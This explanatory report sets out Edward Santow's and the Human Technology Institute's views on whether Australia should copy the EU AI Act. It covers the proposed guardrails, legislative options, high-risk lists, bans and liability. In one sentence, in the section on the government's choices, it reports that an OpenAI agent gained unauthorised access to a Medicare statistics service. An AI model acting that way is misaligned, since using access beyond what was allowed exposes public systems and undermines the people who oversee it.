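# Edward Santow on Australian AI regulation compared with the EU AI Act

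## What were Australia's options when Santow compared them with the EU AI Act?

Edward Santow is an Australian professor and former Human Rights Commissioner who works on AI regulation and co-directs the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney. Since 2023, he and his HTI colleagues have compared Australia's choices with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They argue that Australians should be at least as effectively protected from AI harms as people in Europe, and that Australia can achieve this without copying the Act's text or structure.

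Santow came to AI policy through human rights. As Human Rights Commissioner, he was responsible for the 2021 *Human Rights and Technology* report. He later joined the temporary AI Expert Group, which the federal government set up in 2024 to advise on high-risk AI, so he was close to the proposals he went on to assess. ADM+S, a research centre with three of its own members in the group, wrote in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group led the development of the government's September 2024 proposals for AI legislation. In the document containing those proposals, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the group's task only as giving advice. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) responded for HTI that October in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. Santow was one of the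 four authors, and they disclosed his membership of the group.

### The European law

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties as risk rises. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission describes four levels of risk and separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

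| Part of the Act | Everyday example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Software that reads employees' emotions at work | Ban | 2 February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for a ninth |
| High-risk systems | A tool that sorts job applicants' CVs | Safeguards before sale and oversight in use | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
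| Transparency duties | A chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new rules | Not applicable |
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | Transparency and copyright duties, with more for the riskiest models | 2 August 2025 |

Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider (the Act's word for a developer) must assess and reduce its risks, use good data, make the system log its activity, write technical documentation and design for human oversight. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must then supervise and monitor it, and both must report serious incidents. Most AI now used in the EU falls outside these requirements. *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council of the EU's public guide to the law, gives video games and spam filters as examples of AI that companies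 can offer freely.

General-purpose models need their own rules because the same model can be used harmlessly in one product and dangerously in another. All providers of these models have some duties. Providers whose models may pose "systemic" risks, because the models are very capable or widely used, must also assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

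Two further duties took effect on 2 December 2026. The first is a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The second requires providers of generative systems that were already on the European market before August 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

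The high-risk duties, however, have not begun. Those for stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027, as law firm Orrick sets out in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI inside products such as lifts and toys start in August 2028.

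The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its statement on adopting the change, presented the omnibus as a way to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive. The European Commission also gave a practical reason. In May 2023 it had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk AI, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but without them companies have little guidance on how to comply, and authorities have little to check against. Anyone who compared Australia with Europe in 2024 was therefore comparing it with a law whose text was complete but whose central duties were still years from applying.

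### Australia's starting point

Australia had no general AI statute in 2024, but many existing laws already applied to AI. Most Australian legislation is technology-neutral, which means it governs conduct or harm whatever technology people use. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can break anti-discrimination law whether a manager or a computer ranked the candidates. Privacy, consumer, copyright and corporations law apply to AI in the same way. Farthing and colleagues describe this as the conventional approach in Australia and most other countries, with technology-specific statutes as the exception. The Victorian Law Reform Commission explained in *Regulating AI* that neutral law stays relevant when technology changes, and that AI-specific rules can close gaps the technology opens.

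For AI in particular, the federal government at first relied on persuasion, issuing eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019. *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024), by the law firm Allens, reported a survey in which 78% of organisations believed their AI systems met the principles, while the figure for implementation was only 29%.

A discussion paper in June 2023 raised the question of binding rules, and the government published an interim response on 17 January 2024, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. Most people who made submissions thought voluntary principles were no longer enough for high-stakes uses, and the government accepted this in its response. It favoured a risk-based approach that would leave uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather largely alone, and it promised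 to set up the expert group that Santow later joined.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave several reasons why existing law fell short. Many statutes place duties on the business that uses an AI system and few on the company that built it. They tend to provide a remedy only after the harm, and their drafters assumed that humans would make the decisions. Proof is also difficult, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that software screened the application, and even the employer may be unable to explain the result. The department cited Amazon, which abandoned a hiring program that had favoured men. These reasons concern enforcement and timing more than missing rights, since sex discrimination in hiring was already unlawful. People could therefore still disagree over whether Australia needed an AI statute or improvements to its existing laws.

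### The ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the government published two documents together. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave organisations ten "guardrails" to follow by choice and created no legal duties. The proposals paper set out ten mandatory guardrails, which developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to meet:

1. Publish an accountability process that shows who is responsible and how the organisation will comply.
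2. Run a process to find and reduce risks.
3. Keep systems secure, and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test models and systems, then monitor them in use.
5. Make it possible for humans to oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI affects decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI and when content comes from AI.
7. Give people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
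8. Share information about risks, data and models with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the guardrails, before putting it on the market.

The first nine mandatory guardrails match the voluntary standard. The tenth voluntary guardrail is consultation with the people an organisation's systems affect, while the tenth mandatory one is certification. The developer, an outside assessor or a government body could carry out the check, and the organisation would have to repeat it periodically and after any significant change to the system.

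The department proposed a set of principles for deciding which systems were high-risk. An organisation would assess how severe and extensive any harm might be to a person's human rights, health or safety, and legal position, and to groups and society. The EU instead lists specific high-risk uses. The department thought principles would work better for new technology and be less likely to catch harmless systems by accident, but it asked the public whether a list would give more certainty. It went further than the EU on general-purpose models, proposing to apply the mandatory guardrails to all of them because nobody can foresee every use.

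Officials drew heavily on the EU AI Act for this draft, and also used Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. They matched individual guardrails to the EU Act's articles on data governance, record-keeping and information for deployers. They wanted Australian companies that sell abroad to face similar requirements in each market. They also wrote that Australians expect at least the protections that citizens of comparable countries have, which is close to Santow's test.

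### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legislative options: amend existing laws, pass framework legislation, or pass an AI Act for the whole economy. It also named an automated CV scanner as high-risk when it determines whether a person is suitable for a job. The department did not apply the options to that example, but its account of how each would operate lets us do so. Suppose a software company sells a retailer a CV scanner that marks women down because it learned from the records of mostly male hires.

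If Parliament amended existing laws one by one, it might add testing and notice requirements to anti-discrimination law and a complaints process to employment law. The regulators that administer those laws would enforce the new duties against the retailer. Businesses know these regimes, and lawmakers could learn as they went. The software company might avoid new duties, though, because Parliament could add pre-sale duties only to regimes that already allow them, such as the law on medical products. A bank that bought a similar scoring tool for loans could face a different definition of high-risk AI and different penalties. The department expected this route to be slow, and warned that some regulators might put off the work because they lacked money or technical skill.

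Framework legislation would place the definition of high-risk AI and the ten guardrails in a single statute. That statute would not affect the CV scanner until Parliament also amended anti-discrimination or employment law to refer to it. The existing regulator could then enforce the guardrails with its existing powers and penalties. The retailer and the bank would work from the same definitions, but whether the software company owed any duties would still depend on the reach of the amended law. Australia has already used this technique in the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers that operate through other statutes.

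An economy-wide AI Act would bind both companies directly. The software company would have to test its tool and complete the conformity assessment before selling it, so it could find the bias before any woman lost an interview. The retailer would have to tell applicants about the tool, supervise it and hear complaints. An AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce these duties where no other regulator did, and a rejected applicant would keep her claim under discrimination law. The department saw this as the most consistent option. Its drawbacks were the risk of duplicate obligations and the time and money needed to set up a regulator.

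The department modelled this last option more closely on the Canadian bill than on the EU AI Act. The Canadian bill leaves out areas that other laws already cover, such as medical devices. Similarly, an Australian sector's own law could take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the standard of the proposed Australian AI Act. All the options used the same ten guardrails. They differed mainly in whether the duties would apply to developers, how soon they would cover the whole economy and who would enforce them.

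According to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), consultation closed on 4 October 2024 and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. In its submission, HTI considered either framework legislation or an AI Act suitable if carefully drafted. At the end of 2024, the government had not yet chosen an option.

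## Should Australia copy the EU AI Act?

HTI has opposed copying the EU AI Act since August 2023, when the Act was still a draft. That month, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) responded for HTI to the government's discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. A few days later, they published a shorter version of their argument for general readers (Santow, Davis and Farthing, *Do we need a new law for AI?*, 2023).

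### The argument of August 2023

Existing law already covers AI, even though technology companies imply otherwise when they call for regulation. Santow and colleagues therefore put much of the blame on weak enforcement, and wanted regulators, courts, lawyers and community organisations to do more. Their submission described cases in which existing law had worked. In 2020 the Federal Court found that the hotel site Trivago had misled customers about finding them the cheapest rates, because its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more. Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. In 2021 the privacy regulator found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had unlawfully collected Australians' biometric information from the internet. Neither case needed an AI statute, but they are weaker evidence that enforcement generally fails, since the regulator acted and won in both.

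Davis and colleagues accepted that the law also has gaps, and they meant more by this than missing rules. A regulator may have no power to obtain information about how an AI system works. A lawful use may still cause harm, or a penalty may be too small to deter a breach that affects thousands of people. They wanted Parliament to fill most gaps with technology-neutral law, and to make exceptions for technologies with unusual risks, such as nuclear technology and facial recognition. They proposed this order of reform:

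1. Work out how existing technology-neutral laws apply, or should apply, to AI.
2. Fill gaps, as a general rule, with technology-neutral law.
3. Where the law is adequate but poorly applied, take the problem up with the regulators, courts and others responsible.
4. Pass technology-specific law where neutral law is inadequate or unsuitable.

A government that began with the European text would be starting at step four. Davis and colleagues also objected to putting every legal duty concerning AI in a single statute. They thought this might appeal to other jurisdictions but would not suit Australia, and gave little further explanation. Their position differs less from Europe's approach than it sounds, because European privacy, consumer and discrimination laws still apply alongside the EU AI Act.

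### An AI Act with few AI duties

The same submission recommended an "Australian AI Act". This is consistent with the rest of its argument because the proposed Act was framework legislation. Most duties would stay in privacy, consumer, discrimination and other laws, and the Act would add what all of those laws lacked.

Parliament could use an Australian AI Act to carry out reforms that earlier official reviews had recommended, including amendments to other statutes. The Act would also define shared terms. Davis and colleagues gave the example of "reasons". If a person has a right to reasons for a decision that AI contributed to, the Act could clarify what the decision-maker must explain. The Act would also let the industry minister make detailed rules, which can be updated faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

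They wanted the minister to use that power for an assurance framework, under which companies would assess an AI project's risks and show that they had controlled them. They based it on the New South Wales framework for government agencies. Agencies assess their smaller projects themselves, and an outside committee reviews AI projects worth more than A$5 million.

Finally, the Act would create an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business, watch for new risks and help coordinate federal and state policy. The Commissioner would not enforce the law. A consumer regulator investigating a pricing algorithm, for instance, could ask the Commissioner how such systems work, but would still have to bring the case itself. The Human Rights Commission had recommended an almost identical body in 2021, and Davis and colleagues disclosed that two of them had been responsible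 for that recommendation. The Commissioner could provide expertise that regulators lacked, but not money or legal power, so the plan also depended on giving existing regulators more of both.

### Did the position change in 2024?

By October 2024 the government had proposed its ten guardrails, and HTI was addressing a narrower question. Farthing and colleagues assumed that the government would go ahead with something similar, and took no view on whether its overall mix of technology-neutral and technology-specific law was desirable.

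They wrote that reforms to privacy, copyright, consumer and administrative law would not be enough for high-risk AI, and that amending laws one by one could produce inconsistent and overlapping rules. HTI instead found two options suitable: framework legislation (Option 2) and an economy-wide AI Act (Option 3). If the government chose an economy-wide Act, they wanted it to resemble Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) more than the EU AI Act, because the Canadian bill was simpler and probably easier to apply.

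| | August 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Enforce them and fill gaps, mostly with neutral law | Keep them and add guardrails for high-risk AI |
| Purpose of an AI statute | Define terms, create an adviser, authorise detailed rules | Make the guardrails binding on developers and deployers |
| Public body | An advisory AI Commissioner | One or more regulators, or an industry ombudsman, to enforce the guardrails |
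| Foreign model | Do not copy the EU's text or structure | For an economy-wide Act, stay closer to Canada's bill |

HTI had become more willing to accept a broad AI statute. A law that binds companies directly and has a regulator to enforce it goes well beyond the 2023 framework Act, but it does not contradict the earlier submission. Step four already allowed for AI-specific law, and an economy-wide Act would leave other laws in place, so it would not be the all-inclusive statute that HTI had opposed. The texts show that Santow came to regard such an Act as acceptable. Whether it was his first choice is unclear, because he and his co-authors were advising on the government's plan rather than proposing their own.

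### The Canadian model

AIDA was one part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) recounts that the government introduced AIDA in June 2022 to regulate AI comprehensively. AIDA would have covered "high-impact" systems in trade between provinces and with other countries. Companies would have had duties throughout a system's life, and a new AI and Data Commissioner would have been part of the industry department.

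According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27*, the factors that made a system high-impact under the Canadian bill included possible harm to health, safety or human rights, the severity of that harm and the number of people affected. HTI wanted Australia to weigh factors in a similar way. In their consultation question, Australian officials nevertheless grouped Canada with the EU as places that list high-risk uses.

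The bill never became law. A parliamentary committee was still reviewing it clause by clause when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, three months after HTI's submission, and all pending bills lapsed (Gowling WLG, *Federal privacy reform*). Many critics had objected that the government introduced AIDA without significant consultation with industry or civil society (Mondaq, *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*). AIDA's failure does not prove that its design was bad, since every other pending bill lapsed too. But no company ever had to comply with it, so HTI's expectation that it would be easier to apply has not been tested.

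### How could anyone measure parity?

HTI's test is hard to apply because neither text that sets it out explains how to measure how well a law protects people. Davis and colleagues asked for an "equivalent level of protection", while Santow and colleagues wrote that Australian law must protect people "at least as effectively" as European law does. The second wording sets a minimum, which Australia could exceed, and makes results matter more than legal form.

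The easiest way to compare the two approaches is to count matching duties, much as officials did when they compared the guardrails with articles of the EU AI Act. Farthing and colleagues gave a good reason to distrust this method. The guardrails mostly require processes that make harm less likely, so a company's compliance doesn't determine whether it injures anyone. Two countries with identical duties could also protect people very differently if only one enforced them.

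It is more informative to follow the same case through both legal systems. Take the woman whose job application a biased CV scanner marked down. Sex discrimination in hiring is unlawful in Australia and in the EU, so her basic right is the same. The comparison then turns on practical questions:

- Did anyone have to test the tool before selling it?
- Would she learn that the employer had used it?
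- Could she obtain the evidence to prove discrimination?
- What remedy would she receive, and how soon?

Australia has no general equivalent of the testing duties that the EU will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. Until then, job applicants in Europe do not have that protection either. Whether Australia meets the test therefore depends partly on whether one compares laws as written or laws in force.

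Farthing and colleagues noted that Meta told the Australian Parliament its European customers could refuse to let it train generative AI on their personal data. Meta had not given Australians that choice, because no Australian law required it. Europeans have the choice because of data protection law, not the EU AI Act, so Australia could copy the whole Act and Australians would still not have it. The example supports Santow and colleagues' view that reform should start with privacy law. Australia's Privacy Act also has a general exemption for small businesses, which Farthing and colleagues said leaves millions of people unprotected from many kinds of privacy breach.

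Even careful comparisons of this kind would not settle whether Australia had reached "parity" if it did better than Europe on misleading advertising but worse on biometric surveillance. HTI does not say whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. If it can, Australia could reach parity and still have serious gaps. Reading parity to mean that Australia must match Europe on each serious risk better fits HTI's concern with human rights.

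### The dispute over a standalone Act

Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* that most submissions on the 2024 proposals supported urgent action but differed on its form. Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone, EU-style Act. The MEAA, the union for journalists and artists, called an economy-wide Act the only option that would make AI safe and responsible.

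The best argument for an economy-wide Act is that it could prevent harm. Electronic Frontiers Australia, in *EFA condemns Government's opportunity-first AI Plan*, later described existing law as a patchwork that mostly operates after the event. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* made the related criticism that some risks affect privacy, competition, employment and national security at the same time. HTI largely agrees. Davis and colleagues supported risk-based regulation partly because it can deal with risks before they cause harm, and Farthing and colleagues rejected piecemeal reform. But HTI believes framework legislation could also work. That depends on Parliament following through with amendments to each sector's law. The supporters of an economy-wide Act have the better case on speed and coverage.

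The Technology Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, opposed both a new AI Act and a single AI regulator. It argued that a new regulator would be slow and expensive to set up, and would concentrate expertise in one agency when every regulator needs it. Australia's four largest banks also opposed a standalone Act. HTI's advisory Commissioner would partly address the concern about expertise, since its job would be to help existing regulators. On cost, Farthing and colleagues replied that the guardrails would probably not affect common small-business uses such as data entry and marketing automation. Davis and colleagues added that unclear law can discourage responsible companies while careless ones carry on. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that regulation always impedes innovation, but it does not show that a new regulator would be worth the money.

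Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, took part in the negotiations over the EU AI Act and warned Australia against following it completely. In Capital Brief's *The lessons Australia must learn from the EU's sweeping AI curbs*, he said European lawmakers had been "carried away" by the idea that everything about AI was new, and had not checked what 116 other laws already addressed. His advice to use existing law where possible is close to HTI's step one. His first-hand account is useful, but it concerns how to begin and leaves open how much new law Australia would need afterwards.

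Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), criticised the European model as too weak for AI in health care. Under the EU AI Act, companies largely manage the risks of their own high-risk systems. Yusoff preferred the approach of Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, which prohibits making, breeding or supplying a genetically modified organism unless the activity falls into a permitted category, such as one that requires a licence. An independent regulator assesses the risks using scientific evidence, without weighing them against economic benefits.

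If Yusoff is right, Australia could match Europe and still leave patients poorly protected. HTI can reply that matching Europe is only a minimum, and that its fourth step allows special laws for particular risks. But its 2024 proposals were much closer to the European approach than to gene regulation. Farthing and colleagues proposed letting companies assess whether their own systems were high-risk, with an optional independent review, and counting a system's public benefits in that assessment. They did not explain why this would be safe enough for a diagnostic tool whose errors could injure patients.

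### What the government chose

In December 2025 the government rejected a standalone Act. In its National AI Plan, it relied on existing laws and abandoned the mandatory guardrails, as MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The government also dropped its own proposal for an expert advisory body, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (2026). This approach matched HTI's preference for existing law but left out the framework Act and the Commissioner that HTI also wanted.

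The government changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards under a single framework. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for the supporting legislation. On 10 November Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The announcement came after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, 2026).

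This regulator would have the enforcement powers that HTI's Commissioner lacked, but it would cover far fewer companies than the 2024 guardrails would have. The announced duties would not apply to a small firm selling a biased CV scanner unless it built frontier models. Later in November, a parliamentary committee also recommended an AI safety regulator, as one of more than 40 proposals that the government has yet to turn into law (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, 2026).

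## Which parts of the EU AI Act would he borrow, change or avoid?

Santow's most detailed answer is in HTI's October 2024 submission on the mandatory guardrails, which he wrote with Farthing and others. They borrowed two pieces of European wording and rejected a simple list of high-risk uses. They compared only some of their proposals with European law, so the other contrasts in this table are this report's own, based on comparing the submission with the EU AI Act.

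| Feature | European law | HTI's proposal | Did HTI compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Article 3 of the Act | Adopt this or another major jurisdiction's | Yes |
| Serious effects on a person | "Legal or similarly significant" effects, from data protection law | Adopt the phrase | Yes |
| High-risk AI | List of uses, with exceptions | Weigh several factors | Partly; it criticised lists in general |
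| Bans | Written into the Act | A minister can impose them | No |
| Defence and national security | Outside the Act | Exemptions case by case | No |
| Compliance checks | Mostly by the provider | By outside auditors or regulators | No |
| Liability | A proposed directive, which the Commission later dropped | Deployer liable unless it shows that someone else was responsible | Yes |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties | No concluded view | No |

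### The borrowed wording

Lawyers have no agreed definition of AI, so Farthing and colleagues suggested adopting one that already had legal force elsewhere, such as the one in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Crowe and Kapilan (2024), in *EU regulates AI*, note that this is consistent with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes Australia. Australia could therefore adopt the wording without accepting the rest of the European law.

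The word "infers" in the European definition separates AI from software that only follows rules people have written. This matters in Australia because of Robodebt, a scheme in which the federal government unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income. Averaging is a fixed calculation, so the scheme would probably fall outside the definition. Davis and colleagues used Robodebt to show that harm can come from the way officials and software interact. Farthing and colleagues wanted to treat government decision-making as a sign of high risk, but guardrails that apply only to AI could still miss a similar scheme, which technology-neutral law would then have to cover.

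HTI also borrowed the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The department had proposed a clumsier phrase that singled out defamation, and the Australian government had already agreed to use the European wording in its Privacy Act reforms. European guidance gives online recruitment and the automatic refusal of credit as examples, so the phrase would cover the woman whose application a biased CV scanner marked down.

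Farthing and colleagues would use the phrase to help determine whether a system is high-risk. They would also use it to identify the decisions that companies must be able to explain, and for which deployers must tell people how to seek human review. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation uses almost the same words, and applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists.

### Should the law list high-risk uses?

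Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. HTI preferred a matrix of factors, none of which would settle the result alone. It kept the department's draft principles, which cover harm to people, groups and society, and added financial loss, the setting in which a company uses the system, the likelihood of each effect and any public benefit.

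Human rights law would define what counts as harm. Australia has no federal Human Rights Act, so Farthing and colleagues pointed to the rights in the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, which Parliament uses when it examines new laws. Courts and other bodies have interpreted these rights for decades. Human rights law also provides a way to resolve conflicts. A limit on most rights must have a legitimate purpose, be likely to achieve it and go no further than necessary. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited.

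The EU also considers fundamental rights when it decides what is high-risk. The main difference is that European lawmakers weighed the risks in advance and wrote the results into a list, while HTI would have each company weigh the risks of its own system.

Farthing and colleagues gave two examples of how a list of high-risk settings could fail. In one, a hospital uses AI to manage its staff's stationery. The tool has no effect on patients, but a law that treated all AI in health care as high-risk would still impose compliance costs. In the other, a supermarket matches customers' faces to their social media profiles and builds a database of their shopping habits without permission. Supermarkets seem less risky than hospitals, so the list might miss this serious intrusion.

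Both examples are good arguments against listing whole sectors, which the EU doesn't do. *Annex III* lists specific uses, such as assessing eligibility for public health services, pricing health insurance and deciding which emergency patients to treat first, rather than health care as a whole. Some medical devices are high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products. The stationery tool fits none of these categories. It would become high-risk if the hospital also used it to monitor and evaluate individual nurses, because *Annex III* includes that use in any workplace.

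The supermarket tool is probably already on the high-risk list. *Annex III* includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from physical features without their active involvement, and it does not exempt shops. *Biometrics*, the European Commission's page of examples, includes a high-risk system that identifies someone by comparing a CCTV picture with indexed pictures from the internet, which is very close to HTI's example.

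The tool could even be illegal. Article 5 bans AI that creates or expands facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban targets a step before facial recognition itself. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch gives Clearview AI, the company that broke Australian privacy law, as an example. If the supermarket's supplier had collected faces from social media this way, the ban would probably apply. Even if the supplier had obtained them lawfully, the tool would be high-risk and the supermarket would have to comply with data protection law.

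The EU list also has an exception, which the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out in full. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

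A program that finds duplicate job applications could qualify for the exception, which the stationery tool would not need. The supermarket could not use the exception because it never applies to systems that profile people.

The European list therefore gives the result HTI wanted in both cases. Elsewhere, HTI's submission gives a stronger example. The consumer group CHOICE reported that an Airbnb algorithm was removing people it classified as sex workers, with no explanation or review. None of the uses in *Annex III* clearly covers this, while HTI's factors include harm to groups. Crowe and Kapilan explain that the European Commission can add uses to the list only within the existing eight areas and only for risks at least as great as those already there. A ban from a holiday rental site would be hard to fit within those limits.

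Farthing and colleagues also predicted that exceptions would take away a list's main attraction, its simplicity. Europe's experience supports them. The European Commission had to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft in May.

HTI's matrix would need guidance too. Farthing and colleagues would count safeguards such as human oversight when deciding whether a system is high-risk. A company could then argue that its safeguards make a dangerous system low-risk, and so escape the legal duty to maintain them. Farthing and colleagues did not address this weakness, but Parliament could prevent it by requiring companies to assess risk before taking safeguards into account.

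HTI proposed independent review of companies' own risk assessments, which could be compulsory in some contexts, such as weapons, but it did not propose a register of systems that companies had judged to be low-risk. In Europe, a provider that uses the exception must document its reasons and register the system. The 2026 Digital Omnibus simplified the registration form but kept the duty to register. Without a similar duty, an Australian regulator might never learn about the mistakes it most needs to correct, where companies have wrongly judged a system to be low-risk.

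### Bans and facial recognition

The EU's bans are in Article 5, so European lawmakers must amend the Act to add another, as they did for AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Farthing and colleagues wanted a minister to be able to prohibit an AI system or technology that restricts human rights without justification, or to declare it high-risk. The minister would act by legislative instrument, a kind of regulation that either house of Parliament can usually overturn.

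A minister could respond faster than Parliament, but could also do nothing. HTI proposed no initial list of bans, so when the law began, Australians could have less protection than Europeans from practices such as social scoring, unless another Australian law already prohibited them. Parliament could solve this by enacting a short list of bans and letting the minister add to it, which would better fit HTI's aim of parity.

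HTI's one example of AI it considered unacceptable was software that claims to detect emotions or sexual orientation from people's faces, when used to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. A landlord could therefore use it to choose tenants in the EU, with safeguards, while HTI's reasoning points towards a ban. A system that reads video game players' expressions to improve the game is also high-risk according to the Commission, but HTI's proposed prohibition would not cover it because it makes no important decision about the player.

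For facial recognition, HTI had already published a more detailed model law in 2022, which Davis and colleagues summarised the following year. It would require everyone who develops or uses the technology to assess its effects, and would prohibit any use assessed as high-risk. The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows most high-risk systems if companies meet its requirements.

The model law contains three kinds of exception. The regulator could allow a use that human rights law justifies, such as a tool that helps blind people understand the emotions of those around them. The law also exempts particular law enforcement and security purposes, with extra protections, and genuine academic research. People could still use their faces to log in to their own accounts, which Davis and colleagues considered lower-risk. The EU also leaves such verification off its high-risk list.

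### Defence and national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply if the system also has a civilian or policing purpose. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Australian Parliament has no such restriction, so it has less reason to copy the exclusion.

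Farthing and colleagues opposed any general exemption for defence and security organisations. They argued that these organisations use some of the most dangerous AI, including weapons and intrusive surveillance, and should at least test it and reduce its risks. An agency that could not safely meet a particular duty would apply to an independent authority for an exemption, much as police apply for a warrant. For instance, if publishing information would expose a lawful operation, the authority could excuse the agency from publishing it, and another watchdog could oversee the system in private.

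They cited Australia's workplace safety law as a precedent. The head of the defence force can exempt particular activities from it, and troops overseas do not have to report deaths immediately or preserve the scene of an incident. The rest of the law still applies. This shows that narrow exemptions can work for the military, but it supports HTI's proposal for an independent authority less well, because a minister approves the exemptions under the safety law.

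### Who checks that companies comply?

Most European providers of listed high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. The European Union's Digital Omnibus states that outside assessment currently concerns only one area of *Annex III*, biometrics. AI in a regulated product follows that product's procedure, which may involve an outside body. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, says that a system is presumed to comply if it follows Europe's technical standards.

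Farthing and colleagues thought self-assessment would not be enough on its own. They suggested that independent auditors certify most high-risk systems and that regulators certify the riskiest. The company selling the biased CV scanner could assess the scanner itself in Europe but would need an outside auditor under this plan. HTI would therefore require stricter checks than the EU, even though HTI's method of classifying systems gives companies more discretion.

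Finding people who can do the audits would be difficult. Farthing and colleagues acknowledged that no Australian industry had mature AI auditing, and that experts were still working out what compliance with the main international management standard means. They also described how companies avoided the requirements of New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software, or did not publish poor results. Australia would need more auditors for each high-risk system than Europe does, so its delay could be even longer than Europe's.

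HTI proposed two more guardrails. Organisations would have to plan how to retire a high-risk system safely, including what happens to its data and to services that depend on it. Government agencies would have to consult the people a system affects, and HTI wanted companies to have some form of consultation duty too. HTI was less certain about requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies, since good testing and oversight should deal with most problems earlier. The EU already requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human supervisors can stop them.

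### Who pays when AI causes harm?

HTI explained part of its approach with an imaginary bank and a small business, Company X. The bank uses an AI tool to decide whether to give the business more credit. The tool is accurate for companies with turnover above A$10 million but often wrong about smaller ones, and nobody has tested it as the guardrails require. The bank refuses the credit and Company X loses money.

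Company X already has a possible claim, because the bank promised to use the care and skill of a prudent banker when choosing its assessment methods. A provision that HTI calls "piggy-back" would let the company use the breach of the testing guardrail to support that claim. The company would still have to prove its case, and someone with no existing claim could not sue over the guardrail alone. Farthing and colleagues adapted the idea from Victoria's human rights charter. They had reservations about a new right to sue because a company might break a guardrail without hurting anyone.

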